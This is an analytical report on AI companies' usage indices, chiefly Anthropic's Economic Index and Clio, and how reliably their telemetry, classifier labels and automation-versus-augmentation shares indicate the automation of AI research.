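# Usage-data indices of AI-assisted software and research work

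## What usage indices are and why people read research automation from them

A usage index is a statistic that an AI developer computes from its own records of how people use its products and publishes at intervals. The main series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, started in February 2025. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google (the maker of Gemini) have since published similar studies. Anthropic started the index to track AI's effects on work across the whole economy, and its founding paper is about occupations in general. But much of what people do with these models is programming, and building AI systems is largely programming too, so readers have started to also read these figures as a sign of how much of the work of developing AI is now done by AI itself.

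*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, published by The Next Web, is a press account of *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Even if the 80% figure in the headline is exactly right, a reader would need further assumptions to infer from it how far AI has taken over research at Anthropic.

For Claude's share of code written to indicate how much research is automated, writing code would have to be a large and fairly steady part of the research, because the figure covers nothing else. Staff at an AI company also decide which ideas are worth trying, and Claude could write all the code while people still made those decisions. The code would also have to be work that people would otherwise have done. Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines a day starts asking Claude for another 400 lines of throwaway plotting scripts that she would never have written herself.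 Claude's share of her code is now 80%, but she still does all the work she did before. The share also leaves out the work of reviewing AI-written code, and The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic. Finally, someone outside the company would need a reason to trust the count.

### Terms

Usage indices are built from telemetry, the records a product sends to its maker, such as conversations, session times, tool calls (the commands a model issues to other software) and tokens (the small units in which a model reads and writes text). What the telemetry contains depends on the surface, meaning the route by which people reach a model. Surfaces include chat products such as Claude.ai, the programming interface (API) through which other companies build Claude into their own software, and coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are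 AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little human input. The choice of surface largely determines whose behaviour a statistic describes. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude.ai data as consumer use and API data as mostly business use.

To turn conversations into statistics about work, a developer needs a list of kinds of work. The Economic Index uses O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, which has nearly 20,000 task statements. A language model assigns each conversation to the task that fits it best. The match does not show the user's occupation. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) points out that a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone who wants advice on their own diet. It also notes that O*NET's descriptions are static, so the list has no entry for new work that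 AI creates. Supervising a dozen coding agents at once may be an example.

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four activities: generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (including writing and debugging the code), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Any of these can be automated to any degree, from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to teams of AI systems carrying out the whole sequence. Several of the studies below cover research more broadly, by biologists and physicists as well as computer scientists, and are relevant to AI research automation mostly by analogy.

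Uplift and acceleration are easy to confuse. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies what a worker or team produces in a given time. A programmer who finishes in a morning what used to take her a full day has an uplift of two. Acceleration is an increase in the speed of AI progress itself. The programmer's uplift may add very little acceleration if her team spends most of its time waiting for training runs to finish. Acceleration also doesn't require full automation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report missed the possibility of AI speeding up AI research substantially before it could do all of it.

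Three other kinds of evidence bear on the same questions. Benchmarks show what a model can do in a test. Randomized trials show how AI affects people randomly assigned to use it. Surveys show what people say about their use of AI and its effects.

Telemetry shows what people did with the product but not what they did outside it, so Handa and colleagues could not see what users did with Claude's answers. Publishers have begun to combine the methods for this reason. For its June 2026 index report, Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. Another team at Anthropic surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026 as the baseline for a larger study, which includes a randomized experiment with access to Claude Code.

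### The main releases

Anthropic told reporters at the launch that it would repeat the exercise every six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), but it published six reports in about sixteen months. It followed the founding paper in March 2025 with a report on use after the launch of a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A third report came out that September. The fourth, in January 2026, covered what Anthropic calls "economic primitives", simple measures such as how complex a task is or whether it is for work. The fifth, Massenkoff, Lyubich and McCrory's *Anthropic Economic Index report: Learning curves* (March 2026), drew on February usage, according to NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks*.

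The June 2026 report changed the sampling method. Anthropic says that each earlier report drew on a seven-day sample, and that it now samples a portion of conversations every day. The report also gives separate results for Cowork, a product for longer tasks that the model carries out in many steps. In the same month, Anthropic published a separate study of coding agents, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026).

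Studies of scientists came next, though OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) had already reported weekly counts of science and mathematics messages in January. In September, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, did something similar at Google with a much larger sample and a survey. Two more studies followed in November. Anthropic published *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), whose sampling details appear in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied members of a plan that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. Their messages came from ChatGPT's chat and work modes and from Codex, according to *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西.

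| Date | Release | Publisher | Surface | Sample and period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | First Economic Index paper | Anthropic (Handa and colleagues) | Claude.ai, Free and Pro plans | Over 4 million conversations in all, 1 million for the task analysis; December 2024 and January 2025 |
| March 2025 | *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | Anthropic | Claude.ai | Conversations after that model's launch |
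| September 2025 | Third Economic Index report | Anthropic | Claude.ai and API | Seven-day sample |
| January 2026 | *Economic primitives* | Anthropic | Claude.ai and API | November 2025 |
| March 2026 | *Learning curves* | Anthropic (Massenkoff and colleagues) | Claude.ai | February 2026 |
| June 2026 | Sixth Economic Index report | Anthropic | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API | Daily samples, April and May 2026 included; linked survey of about 9,700 users |
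| June 2026 | Claude Code study | Anthropic | Claude Code, interactive sessions | About 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people; October 2025 to April 2026 |
| June to November 2026 | Company reports on AI's part in AI research, among them *When AI builds itself* (June) | Anthropic | Use inside the company | Internal company evidence |
| September 2026 | *AI in Science* | Google (Codreanu and colleagues) | Gemini | 15 million interactions; survey of over 600 scientists |
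| November 2026 | *AI for scientific discovery* | Anthropic | Chat, Cowork and Claude Code, consumer plans | 207,049 sessions; 2 August to 30 September 2026; survey of 528 scientists |
| November 2026 | *Science at the Frontier* | OpenAI (Liao and colleagues) | ChatGPT and Codex | Over 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists; summer 2026 pilot; survey of 251 of them |

The rows do not form one time series because their coverage and units differ. Anthropic's own reports first covered consumer chat, then chat and API use, and then a mix that includes agents. A difference between two of them may therefore be a composition effect, meaning that the average changed because the developer counted different users or products, not because anyone changed how they work. The units vary between conversations, sessions and messages, and one Claude Code session can contain much more work than one chat.

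### The case for usage data

Anthropic gives its general reason for publishing as "producing reliable data to guide policy", to help workers, employers and governments make decisions while AI is changing fast. The founding paper, by Handa and colleagues, made a more specific argument about the limits of the evidence economists had at the time. Many economists had produced forecasts by asking people or language models to rate whether AI could do a given job or task. One such study from 2023, by Eloundou and co-authors, concluded that software built on language models could one day automate around half of all tasks in the economy. Trials had measured real effects, but in one domain at a time, such as customer service or translation, and surveys came only periodically. Handa and colleagues argued that none of these methods could track how actual use changes as the models improve, but that conversations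 could because they record what people did. On its *Economic Research* page, Anthropic describes this approach as "moving beyond speculation".

The argument from real behaviour is probably strongest for coding agents, because their actions leave records that do not depend on anyone's interpretation of a transcript. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic could compare a classifier's label ("this session created or modified code") with an automatic record of whether the session added or deleted any lines.

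Sample size matters because O*NET lists nearly 20,000 tasks. Even the 9,700 people in Anthropic's linked survey, at one task each, would leave at least half of the tasks without a respondent. A million conversations average about fifty per task, though they are spread very unevenly, and Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least fifteen conversations from at least five accounts.

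Developers can also publish quickly. The founding paper used conversations from December and January and came out in the second week of February. Anthropic closed its sample of scientists' sessions on 30 September and published on 5 November. This speed is an advantage because companies replace their models every few months, and a slow study may describe tools that people have stopped using. Massenkoff and colleagues say one purpose of the index is to understand AI's economic effects as early as possible.

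The argument for usage indices that is hardest to rebut is that only AI labs have the records. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that "a handful of labs" hold the data on real interactions. Outside researchers can use the labs' analyses, which often answer the labs' own questions, or public datasets, which lean towards casual use. *When AI builds itself* makes a similar argument about AI research, saying that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

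People with no product to sell accept much of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the automation of AI research is "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It also judges existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring that automation. Chan and colleagues add that benchmarks mostly test software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas. They fill the gap with a usage figure, citing a statement by Google's parent company that AI generates 50% of new code at Google to show that AI tools are already widespread in this kind of work.

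People infer research automation from usage figures, such as counts of conversations or lines of code, partly because they have little other data. To establish the actual extent of automation, Chan and colleagues would rather have companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, how the company distributes its computing power, and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labour. Companies publish usage figures because their products generate them anyway, and someone measuring research automation from scratch would probably start with other data.

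### Three doubts

Whether the figures can serve as indicators all the same depends on how representative, how verifiable and how manipulable they are.

A sample is representative if its people and their work resemble those we want to know about. Each of the releases leaves out a large part of the people or work. Handa and colleagues excluded all business customers. The Claude Code study excludes sessions that run without a person at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. The scientists in OpenAI's study had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, and some researchers objected that the participants were already interested in using AI, as 许 (2026) reported for a Chinese science newspaper in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*. The problem is worse for AI research, because the people whose work matters most are a few thousand employees of a few companies, and a sample of consumer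 accounts probably contains very little of what they do at work.

A figure is verifiable if someone outside the company can check it. Privacy protections make this harder, for good reasons. OpenAI's team looked only at the labels that an automatic tool gave to scientists' messages, never at the messages themselves. This protected the scientists but, as 许 notes, also ruled out a human check of the labels. Anthropic has released aggregate data from its index, and in 2026 it let three outside groups, including METR, design their own studies of Claude conversations, though it ran the data collection itself. A figure such as the 80% is even harder to check, because the company owns both the code and the records of who wrote it.

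A figure is manipulable if the publisher, or the people it counts, can change it while the underlying work stays the same. The publisher chooses the surface, the period and the definitions. Employees who know that management tracks the AI-written share of code can send trivial edits through the agent. A company may want a high number for customers and investors, but a low one for a regulator who wants to know how close it is to automating its own research. Changes made honestly and for good reasons can also affect the figures. Anthropic rebuilt its data pipeline for the June 2026 report because chat transcripts had stopped capturing how people use Claude, and this made the new figures harder to compare with the old ones.

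## How conversations are turned into statistics

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how its system works with a question from WildChat, a public collection of chats. A user asked an AI assistant how to reduce the use of GPUs, the chips that do the computing, while fine-tuning a large language model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The question is both a coding request and a small piece of AI development, so tracing it shows what can happen to such work when conversations are turned into published percentages.

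Clio, the Anthropic system from which the Economic Index grew, lets analysts see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. A model first summarises each conversation in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the summaries whose numbers are close. A stronger model compares 50 summaries from inside each group with 50 from just outside it, then names the group. Finally, Clio combines the groups into broader ones.

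Clio put the GPU question in a group called "Provide technical guidance on large language model development and implementation". One level up, it was in a group about machine learning in general. At the top level, it was in "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields", together with a chat about which things are epistemologically but not metaphysically real. So whether AI development is visible in Clio's output depends a lot on which level an analyst publishes.

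Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. These results may not hold against someone actively trying to extract private information from Clio-style summaries, which is the subject of *CLIOPATRA* (2026).

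### From a chat to a percentage

The Economic Index uses much of Clio's method but mainly sorts conversations into a fixed list, O\*NET. If someone had typed the GPU question into Claude.ai in December 2024, Anthropic would have had to sample it before counting it. Handa and colleagues' task analysis used a million conversations from 16 to 23 December, which was probably not a typical working week.

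Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations in two ways. One was to pick Claude's replies at random and then keep one per conversation, which makes a chat with twenty replies roughly twenty times as likely to be included as a chat with one. The other was to pick conversations directly, which gives each the same chance. Debugging often takes many turns, so the first method would tend to give coding a larger share of the sample.

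For its September 2025 report, Anthropic also left out conversations that its safety systems had flagged. It excluded those that came through VPNs or hosting services too, presumably because their internet addresses don't show where the user is. This would leave out programmers who work through a company VPN.

In the founding study, a small model then answered yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" The GPU question would pass, as would many other conversations, because the word "possibly" makes the test easy to pass. By Claude's own classification, 23% of the conversations that passed were not for work, though most of these resembled the tasks of some job.

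The next step is to find the task. O\*NET's 19,530 task statements were too many for one prompt, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange them in a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top and 474 narrower ones in the middle. Claude picks one of the 12, then one of the roughly 40 categories below it, then one of the roughly 40 tasks below that. It looks at fewer than a hundred options in total, but it can't recover from a wrong turn near the top. It must also choose a single task. A researcher who asks for hypotheses, a script and a plot in one chat counts once, under whichever of these Claude considers most pertinent. (Handa and colleagues also tried allowing three tasks per conversation and got similar results.)

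The GPU question would probably be assigned to the O\*NET task of modifying existing software to correct errors or improve its performance. O\*NET links each task to one or more occupations, and the Index splits each conversation evenly among them, so four occupations that share a task each get a quarter of a conversation. Adding up the occupations' counts gives the headline shares, such as the 37.2% of conversations that Handa and colleagues assigned to computer and mathematical occupations.

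Anthropic publishes data on a task only if it has at least 15 conversations and 5 accounts. It also publishes groups built up from the conversations themselves, as in Clio. In September 2025, the minimum for these groups was 500 conversations from 250 accounts. In a sample of a million conversations, a kind of AI research that made up less than 0.05% of the total would not appear as its own group, however important it was.

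These cut-offs can change a result considerably. Anthropic had estimated from 100,000 conversations that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. With a million conversations, the minimum of 15 let in many more rare tasks, which would have raised the estimate to roughly 5 points. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic instead set a minimum of 200 conversations for this calculation because that reproduced the earlier 1.8. The choice has some logic, since 200 in a million is close to the share that 15 represented in the smaller sample. But readers who see only the 1.8 cannot tell how much it depends on which rare tasks are included.

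### What later reports added

An O\*NET task shows what a conversation is about, but a "debugging" conversation may fix one line or rework a whole codebase. The economic primitives of January 2026 fill in some of this detail. Claude produces them by answering fixed questions about each transcript, and they cover five subjects:

- **Complexity:** how long a competent professional would need without AI, how long the work took with it, and whether the conversation contains several tasks.
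- **Skill:** how many years of education a reader needs to understand the prompt and the reply, and whether the user could have done the task alone.
- **Use case:** work, coursework or personal.
- **Autonomy:** how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude, from 1 to 5.
- **Success:** whether Claude completed the task.

Autonomy differs from delegation. Someone who asks for a paragraph in French delegates the whole task, but leaves Claude few decisions.

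The main use of these measures so far has been to compare kinds of work. One group of about 148,000 conversations was about developing and debugging software. For the average request in this group, Claude estimated that a professional would need 3.3 hours and that the user and AI together needed about 16 minutes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a speed-up of about twelve, but Claude inferred both times from the transcripts, which don't show how long users spent testing the code afterwards. Claude also judged its own success rate, at 61% for software and 67% overall.

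Anthropic receives API requests without links to earlier exchanges, so each record is a single prompt and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job. Claude rated only 49% of API records as successful. Anthropic suggests that chat users do better because they can clarify and correct. Some of the gap may also come from API records that show one step of a job but not its outcome.

Anthropic used the primitives again in its report on February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations, partly because the sampled week overlapped with academic breaks, which shows the weakness of one-week samples. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the drop was 12 percentage points in countries where students were on holiday and 5 points elsewhere.

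Anthropic has sampled conversations daily since June 2026. In these samples, personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so the choice of days affects the results. The June report also introduced a classifier that sorts conversations into more than 30 categories by what they produce. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, and code and technical work together made up about a sixth. The classifier improves the data for studying research automation because a conversation that explains how fine-tuning works and one that delivers a working training script now get different labels.

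### How accurate the labels are

Anthropic has published two substantial sets of checks, both from the first few months of the method.

| Source | What people or software checked | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Summaries | 200 conversations | 96% accurate |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Membership of groups | 5,904 assignments | On average 3% per group did not clearly belong |
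| Tamkin and colleagues | Whole process, ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic chats | 94% in the right category out of 20 |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Whole process, harmful topics | 19,488 synthetic chats | 84% in the right category out of 18 |
| Handa and colleagues | O\*NET assignment | 150 conversations | 95.3% acceptable at the top level, 91.3% in the middle, 86% for the task itself |
| Handa and colleagues | Interaction mode (the way the user works with Claude) | 150 conversations | 90.7% had the best label |
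| Anthropic, January 2026 | Economic primitives | A small set of chats, plus internal and synthetic API data | "Directionally accurate", no rate given |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Type of output | None described in the chapter on outputs | No rate given |

The 94% is probably the least informative of these numbers, because Claude wrote the synthetic chats to fit known topics and then sorted them, and real conversations are messier. The manual checks used real conversations and found that the summaries failed mostly on long ones with several topics, leaving out some of the requests. This is worrying because coding agents produce long sessions with several topics.

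Handa and colleagues' 86% has a margin of error of plus or minus five to six points because the sample was only 150 conversations. They came from users who had sent feedback, since Anthropic's privacy rules let researchers read those conversations, and such users may not be typical. The raters also judged whether a task was acceptable, which is an easier standard to meet than whether it was the best of 19,530.

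In another test in the same paper, Handa and colleagues compared assigning conversations to O\*NET directly with assigning Clio's groups to O\*NET. The results correlated at 0.95 or more for broad occupational categories. The lowest correlation was 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. The two runs used different weeks and filters, which may explain some of the disagreement, but Handa and colleagues attribute it mainly to near-duplicates in O\*NET, such as two separate tasks for troubleshooting software. Whatever the cause, the results look reliable for broad categories but not for single tasks.

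For the primitives, Anthropic compared each classifier with a human researcher's judgement, revised some and discarded others. It calls the nine it kept directionally accurate, meaning that a higher score usually indicates more of what the classifier is meant to measure. This is enough to support the claim that software requests are more demanding than household ones, but not the claim that 61% of software requests succeed.

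Anthropic also keeps changing the model that classifies conversations. In September 2025 it ran the same August data through two models. The automation share, the percentage of conversations in which people delegate to Claude rather than collaborate with it, was 49% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 45% with the older Sonnet 3.7. By the next report the share had fallen by four points, and Anthropic had switched to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the effects of such switches as modest, but this fall was no larger than the difference it had measured between the two earlier models. It could separate the effect of the switch from a change in usage by running the old data through the new model, as it did in September.

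### Why small shares suffer most

Errors don't cancel out just because a sample is large. Let p be the true share of some category, for example AI research. Let Se, the sensitivity, be the proportion of true cases that the classifier catches, and Sp, the specificity, the proportion of other conversations that it correctly leaves out. Then

observed share = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term is the share of conversations that the classifier correctly labels as AI research, and the second is the share it wrongly labels as AI research. Even a classifier that seems good can inflate the observed share. If p = 5%, Se = 90% and Sp = 95%, the first term is 4.5% and the second is 4.75%, so the observed share is 9.25%, nearly double the true share. More than half of the conversations labelled as AI research are then something else.

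The same classifier does very differently on categories of other sizes:

| True share | Observed share | Observed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 5.9 |
| 5% | 9.25% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 22% | 1.1 |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.95 |

With these error rates, false alarms outnumber misses when a category is rare, because almost every conversation could be wrongly included and there are few true cases to miss. The two balance when the category makes up a third of conversations. Computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of Claude.ai conversations in late 2025, so a figure for coding as a whole can be roughly right while a figure for AI research from an equally good classifier is badly wrong.

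Someone who knows the error rates can work backwards:

p = (observed share + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85, which gives 5%. But the correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the true specificity is 97%, the same observed 9.25% means a true share of 7.2%. If it's 93%, the true share is 2.7%. So if specificity is known only to within two percentage points either way, the highest estimate is more than two and a half times the lowest.

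The classifier's errors also make growth look smaller than it is. If AI research doubled from 5% to 10% of conversations and the classifier stayed the same, the observed share would rise from 9.25% to 13.5%, an increase of about 46%. If Anthropic replaced the classifier in between, the observed share could rise or fall.

The correction needs Se and Sp for AI research in particular, which the published checks don't give. The 86% is an average over all kinds of work. Handa and colleagues put data science and machine learning at about 2% of conversations, so their 150 checked examples probably included about three. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five points takes about 140 true cases, and at 2% a purely random sample would need about 7,000 conversations to include that many. A more efficient design would label many of the conversations that the classifier marks as AI research, together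 with a large random sample of the rest.

The size of the problem depends on the method. A specificity of 95% is plausible for a yes-or-no question such as "is this AI research?" But when a classifier picks one task from thousands, its mistakes are spread over many tasks, so most receive few. The spread is uneven, though, because conversations about AI research are most easily confused with ordinary programming or data analysis, which are very common.

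### Where AI research goes in O\*NET

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that around 5% of API traffic was for developing and evaluating AI systems, which is close to the subject of this report. The error rates in the example above are too pessimistic for this figure, because it comes from groups built up from the data, and in Tamkin and colleagues' check only about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't belong. If this group was as clean, false alarms would add only about 0.15% of traffic, whereas at the example's error rates they could account for the whole 5%. We don't know how much AI development the method missed, for example by putting it in a group about debugging.

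The 5% may also include evaluations of AI systems that aren't research toward a better model, such as a company testing its customer-service bot. The sample came from customers who account for about half of API usage, and it doesn't cover Anthropic's own researchers.

The O\*NET figures are even less helpful because their task descriptions are general. A researcher who fixes a bug in a training script does the same O\*NET task as someone who fixes a bug in an online shop. Both count towards software development, and no later analysis of the published task shares can separate them. O\*NET has many close matches for writing and debugging experiment code but no obvious match for deciding which experiment deserves scarce computing power, so Claude has to pick a nearby task. A rise in AI research could therefore show up as a rise in programming or data analysis, or not at all.

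A student fine-tuning a small model for a class and an engineer training a frontier model may type almost the same question, so a classifier may assign both conversations to the same task. A classifier built to tell them apart would need [a separate list of AI research tasks](), and probably information about the project that a single chat doesn't contain.

### What to count

Most shares in the Index are shares of conversations. To check whether heavy users distort these shares, Handa and colleagues counted accounts instead, and the broad occupational shares barely changed. This suggests that people who open many short chats don't skew the broad shares much, but it provides little information about how much work each chat contains.

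Counting tokens instead of conversations gives very different shares. In the June 2026 data on work-related chat and Cowork conversations, building an app took more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation took about a fifth of the median. In a set of ten explanations and one app, the app would be 9% of the conversations but, on those multiples, about 60% of the tokens. If coding moves from short questions to long agent sessions, its share of tokens can rise steeply while its share of conversations stays flat.

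Tokens measure computing effort, which isn't the same as value. Conversations about better-paid work tend to use more tokens, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. An agent that works for an hour without making progress also uses a lot of tokens.

For a reader interested in automation, hours of human work would be a more useful measure than the number of conversations. In January 2026, the software group made up 14.8% of Claude.ai conversations. Its average request would take a professional an estimated 3.3 hours, against 3.1 hours overall, so the group accounts for roughly 15.8% of the estimated hours. Switching from conversations to hours therefore changes almost nothing for chat. It might matter much more for coding agents, whose sessions vary more in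 length. However, the hours are Claude's estimates, and they include work that nobody would have done without AI.

Anthropic estimates a task's value from the average wage of the occupation matched to it. PPC Land reports that, by this measure, the average value of tasks on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 an hour in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. The method is crude for AI research because it assigns the same wage to every task matched to an occupation. A chat that leads a team to abandon a failed experiment might save weeks of computing time, but it would be valued no more highly than a chat about a plotting error.

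The unit counted also differs between surfaces. A chat with fifty exchanges is one conversation, but a program that makes fifty API calls can produce fifty records. In the June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, and the median Claude Code session that did so had a single human prompt. The two count equally if the unit is the conversation, but the chat counts thirteen times as much if the unit is the human prompt. Neither count measures how much of the writing the person did.

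## Automation and augmentation

Anthropic tries to measure how people divide work with Claude mainly through the automation share, using two categories from labour economics, automation and augmentation. Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as debugging code or cutting hair, each of which a person or a machine can do. A technology automates a task if it substitutes for the labour that used to do it. It augments workers if it complements their labour, making it more productive or more valuable. One technology can do both in the same job. Handa and colleagues cite the economist David Autor, who argued in 2015 that when machines take over some tasks, demand for the people who do the remaining ones can rise.

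Whether a technology substitutes for labour depends on what employers and workers do next. Suppose a bank's programmers start delegating all their test-writing to Claude. The bank may then employ fewer programmers, or it may keep them all and build software that used to be too expensive. The transcripts would look the same either way. Wages can also rise or fall. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic cites an argument by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb that automating part of a job can raise workers' income, because the tasks that AI can't do become more valuable, at least until AI can do the whole job.

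### The five interaction modes

Telemetry doesn't include wages or employment, so Handa and colleagues classified conversations by how the user and the AI interacted. Claude assigned each conversation to one of five interaction modes, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation.

| Mode | Counts as | What happens | Example from the founding paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a complete task with minimal interaction | Formatting technical documentation |
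| Feedback loop | Automation | Claude does the task, guided by feedback from the environment | A user reports one error after another from a Python script |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine something together | A user asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for knowledge or an explanation | How neural networks work |
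| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check the user's own work | Whether the logic of a database query is correct |

The modes are closely tied to particular kinds of work. Handa and colleagues found that most directive conversations were about writing and other content, including business emails and geometry homework, while the vast majority of feedback loops were about coding. Validation was the smallest mode, and nearly all of it was about translations. In its second report, from March 2025, Anthropic found some of the highest directive shares in translators' tasks and the most task iteration in copywriters' and editors' tasks. If the mix of tasks changes, the automation share can therefore change too, even if people approach each task as before.

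All five definitions describe what happens inside a transcript, which can differ from the effect on labour. If a researcher asks Claude to check her training code, which a colleague used to review, that is validation and so counts as augmentation, even though Claude has replaced the colleague's labour. If a developer has Claude translate the menus of her free app into Finnish, that counts as automation, but it replaces no one's labour because she would never have paid anyone to do it.

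The modes are also a poor guide to the pace of research. A student who has Claude reformat a bibliography and a scientist who has it run a week of experiments may each add one directive conversation to the count. Claude may save a researcher more time by explaining why her training runs keep failing than by making a dozen plots for her, but the explanation counts as learning and so lowers the automation share.

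Anthropic sometimes infers effects on labour from the form of conversations. Its June 2026 report compared work conversations by the wage of the occupation whose tasks they involved. In the top third by wage, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn as in the bottom third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic concluded that this "looks more labor-augmenting than labor-displacing", because the users had stayed involved. But the turns show only that someone was still taking part, and an employer could need half as many people even if each of them sends Claude more messages than before.

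In a survey that Anthropic linked to usage data for the same report, respondents with a higher automation share were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job and three less economic aspects of work. We might expect the opposite if delegating tasks to Claude were a sign that a person's job was in danger. But the survey measured only expectations, which could be wrong, and people who already like AI may delegate more. Anthropic got similar results after controlling for how long people had used Claude, a rough proxy for enthusiasm. A better test would compare each occupation's automation share with what later happens to employment in it. Anthropic says that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have already used the distinction between automation and augmentation to study shifts in the labour market.

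### Hard cases

Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation. In a feedback loop, a programmer might ask Claude for a script, run it, and paste back the error message, repeating this until the script works. The classification seems right in that Claude makes every diagnosis and the programmer only copies and pastes text. But the work would stop without her, and in an April 2025 study of coding, Anthropic acknowledged that feedback loops differ from traditional automation because they still require "user supervision and input".

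If the same programmer uses a coding agent that runs the script and reads the errors itself, she types one request instead of six messages, and the session changes from a feedback loop to directive. More of the work is now automated, but the automation share stays the same because it already included both modes. If Anthropic had put feedback loops under augmentation, the share would have risen. The grouping therefore matters a lot for anyone using the share to track the spread of agents.

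Anthropic's examples of a feedback loop have also changed. In the founding paper, the feedback came from the environment, such as an error message. In the June 2026 report, the example is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This feedback comes from the user's taste and is hard to distinguish from Handa and colleagues' example of task iteration, in which a user asks for concrete metrics in a marketing strategy. If the classifier follows the newer example, it will count as automation some conversations that the founding definition would have counted as augmentation.

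A conversation can also look like automation when a person has delegated only one step of a larger plan. For example, a researcher with a theory about why a training method works might design a set of ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time to see what changes, and ask Claude for a script to run them. If Claude writes it at the first attempt, the conversation is directive, even though the theory, the design and the interpretation of the results are all hers. The transcript may contain none of them. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that automating simple tasks can enhance what people can do when those tasks are part of a larger workflow that a person directs. This is probably the usual case in coding, since Anthropic found in its Claude Code study that people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

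The count also depends on how a researcher divides her work into conversations. If she opens a new chat for each of ten steps and Claude completes each one straight away, she adds ten automated conversations, but if she works through the same steps in one long discussion, she probably adds one augmented conversation. The AL0 to AL5 scale of automation levels avoids this problem by grading the research task instead of the conversation, but the grader then has to know what the task was.

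An agent run can count as automation even if nobody reads the results. For example, an engineer might set an agent to test variants of a data filter, move on to something else, and never open the results. If Anthropic samples the session, it counts the same as it would if the results had gone into the next model. Yet the agent has replaced no labour, because nobody would have tested those variants by hand, and the research is no further along. As agents get cheaper, people will probably start more runs that they don't look at.

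In chat, the measure can instead overstate automation. Handa and colleagues point out that users may rework Claude's answers outside the chat window, so some conversations that look like full delegation are actually collaborative. They thought the true share of augmentation might therefore be higher than they had measured.

### The series since January 2025

The table gives the published shares as percentages of conversations or API records. Anthropic's reports don't state the feedback-loop figures for Claude.ai as a whole or for the API, so those below are the automation share minus the directive share and could be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

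| Data from | Surface | Directive | Feedback loop | Automation | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Claude.ai | 27 | 14 | 41 | 56 |
| April 2025 | Claude.ai, coding only | 27.5 | 21.3 | 49 | 51 |
| April 2025 | Claude Code | 43.8 | 35.8 | 79 | 21 |
| August 2025 | Claude.ai | 39 | 10 | 49 | 47 |
| August 2025 | API | – | – | 77 | – |
| November 2025 | Claude.ai | 32 | 13 | 45 | 52 |
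| November 2025 | API | 64 | about 11 | about 75 | – |
| February 2026 | Claude.ai | – | – | – | 53 |

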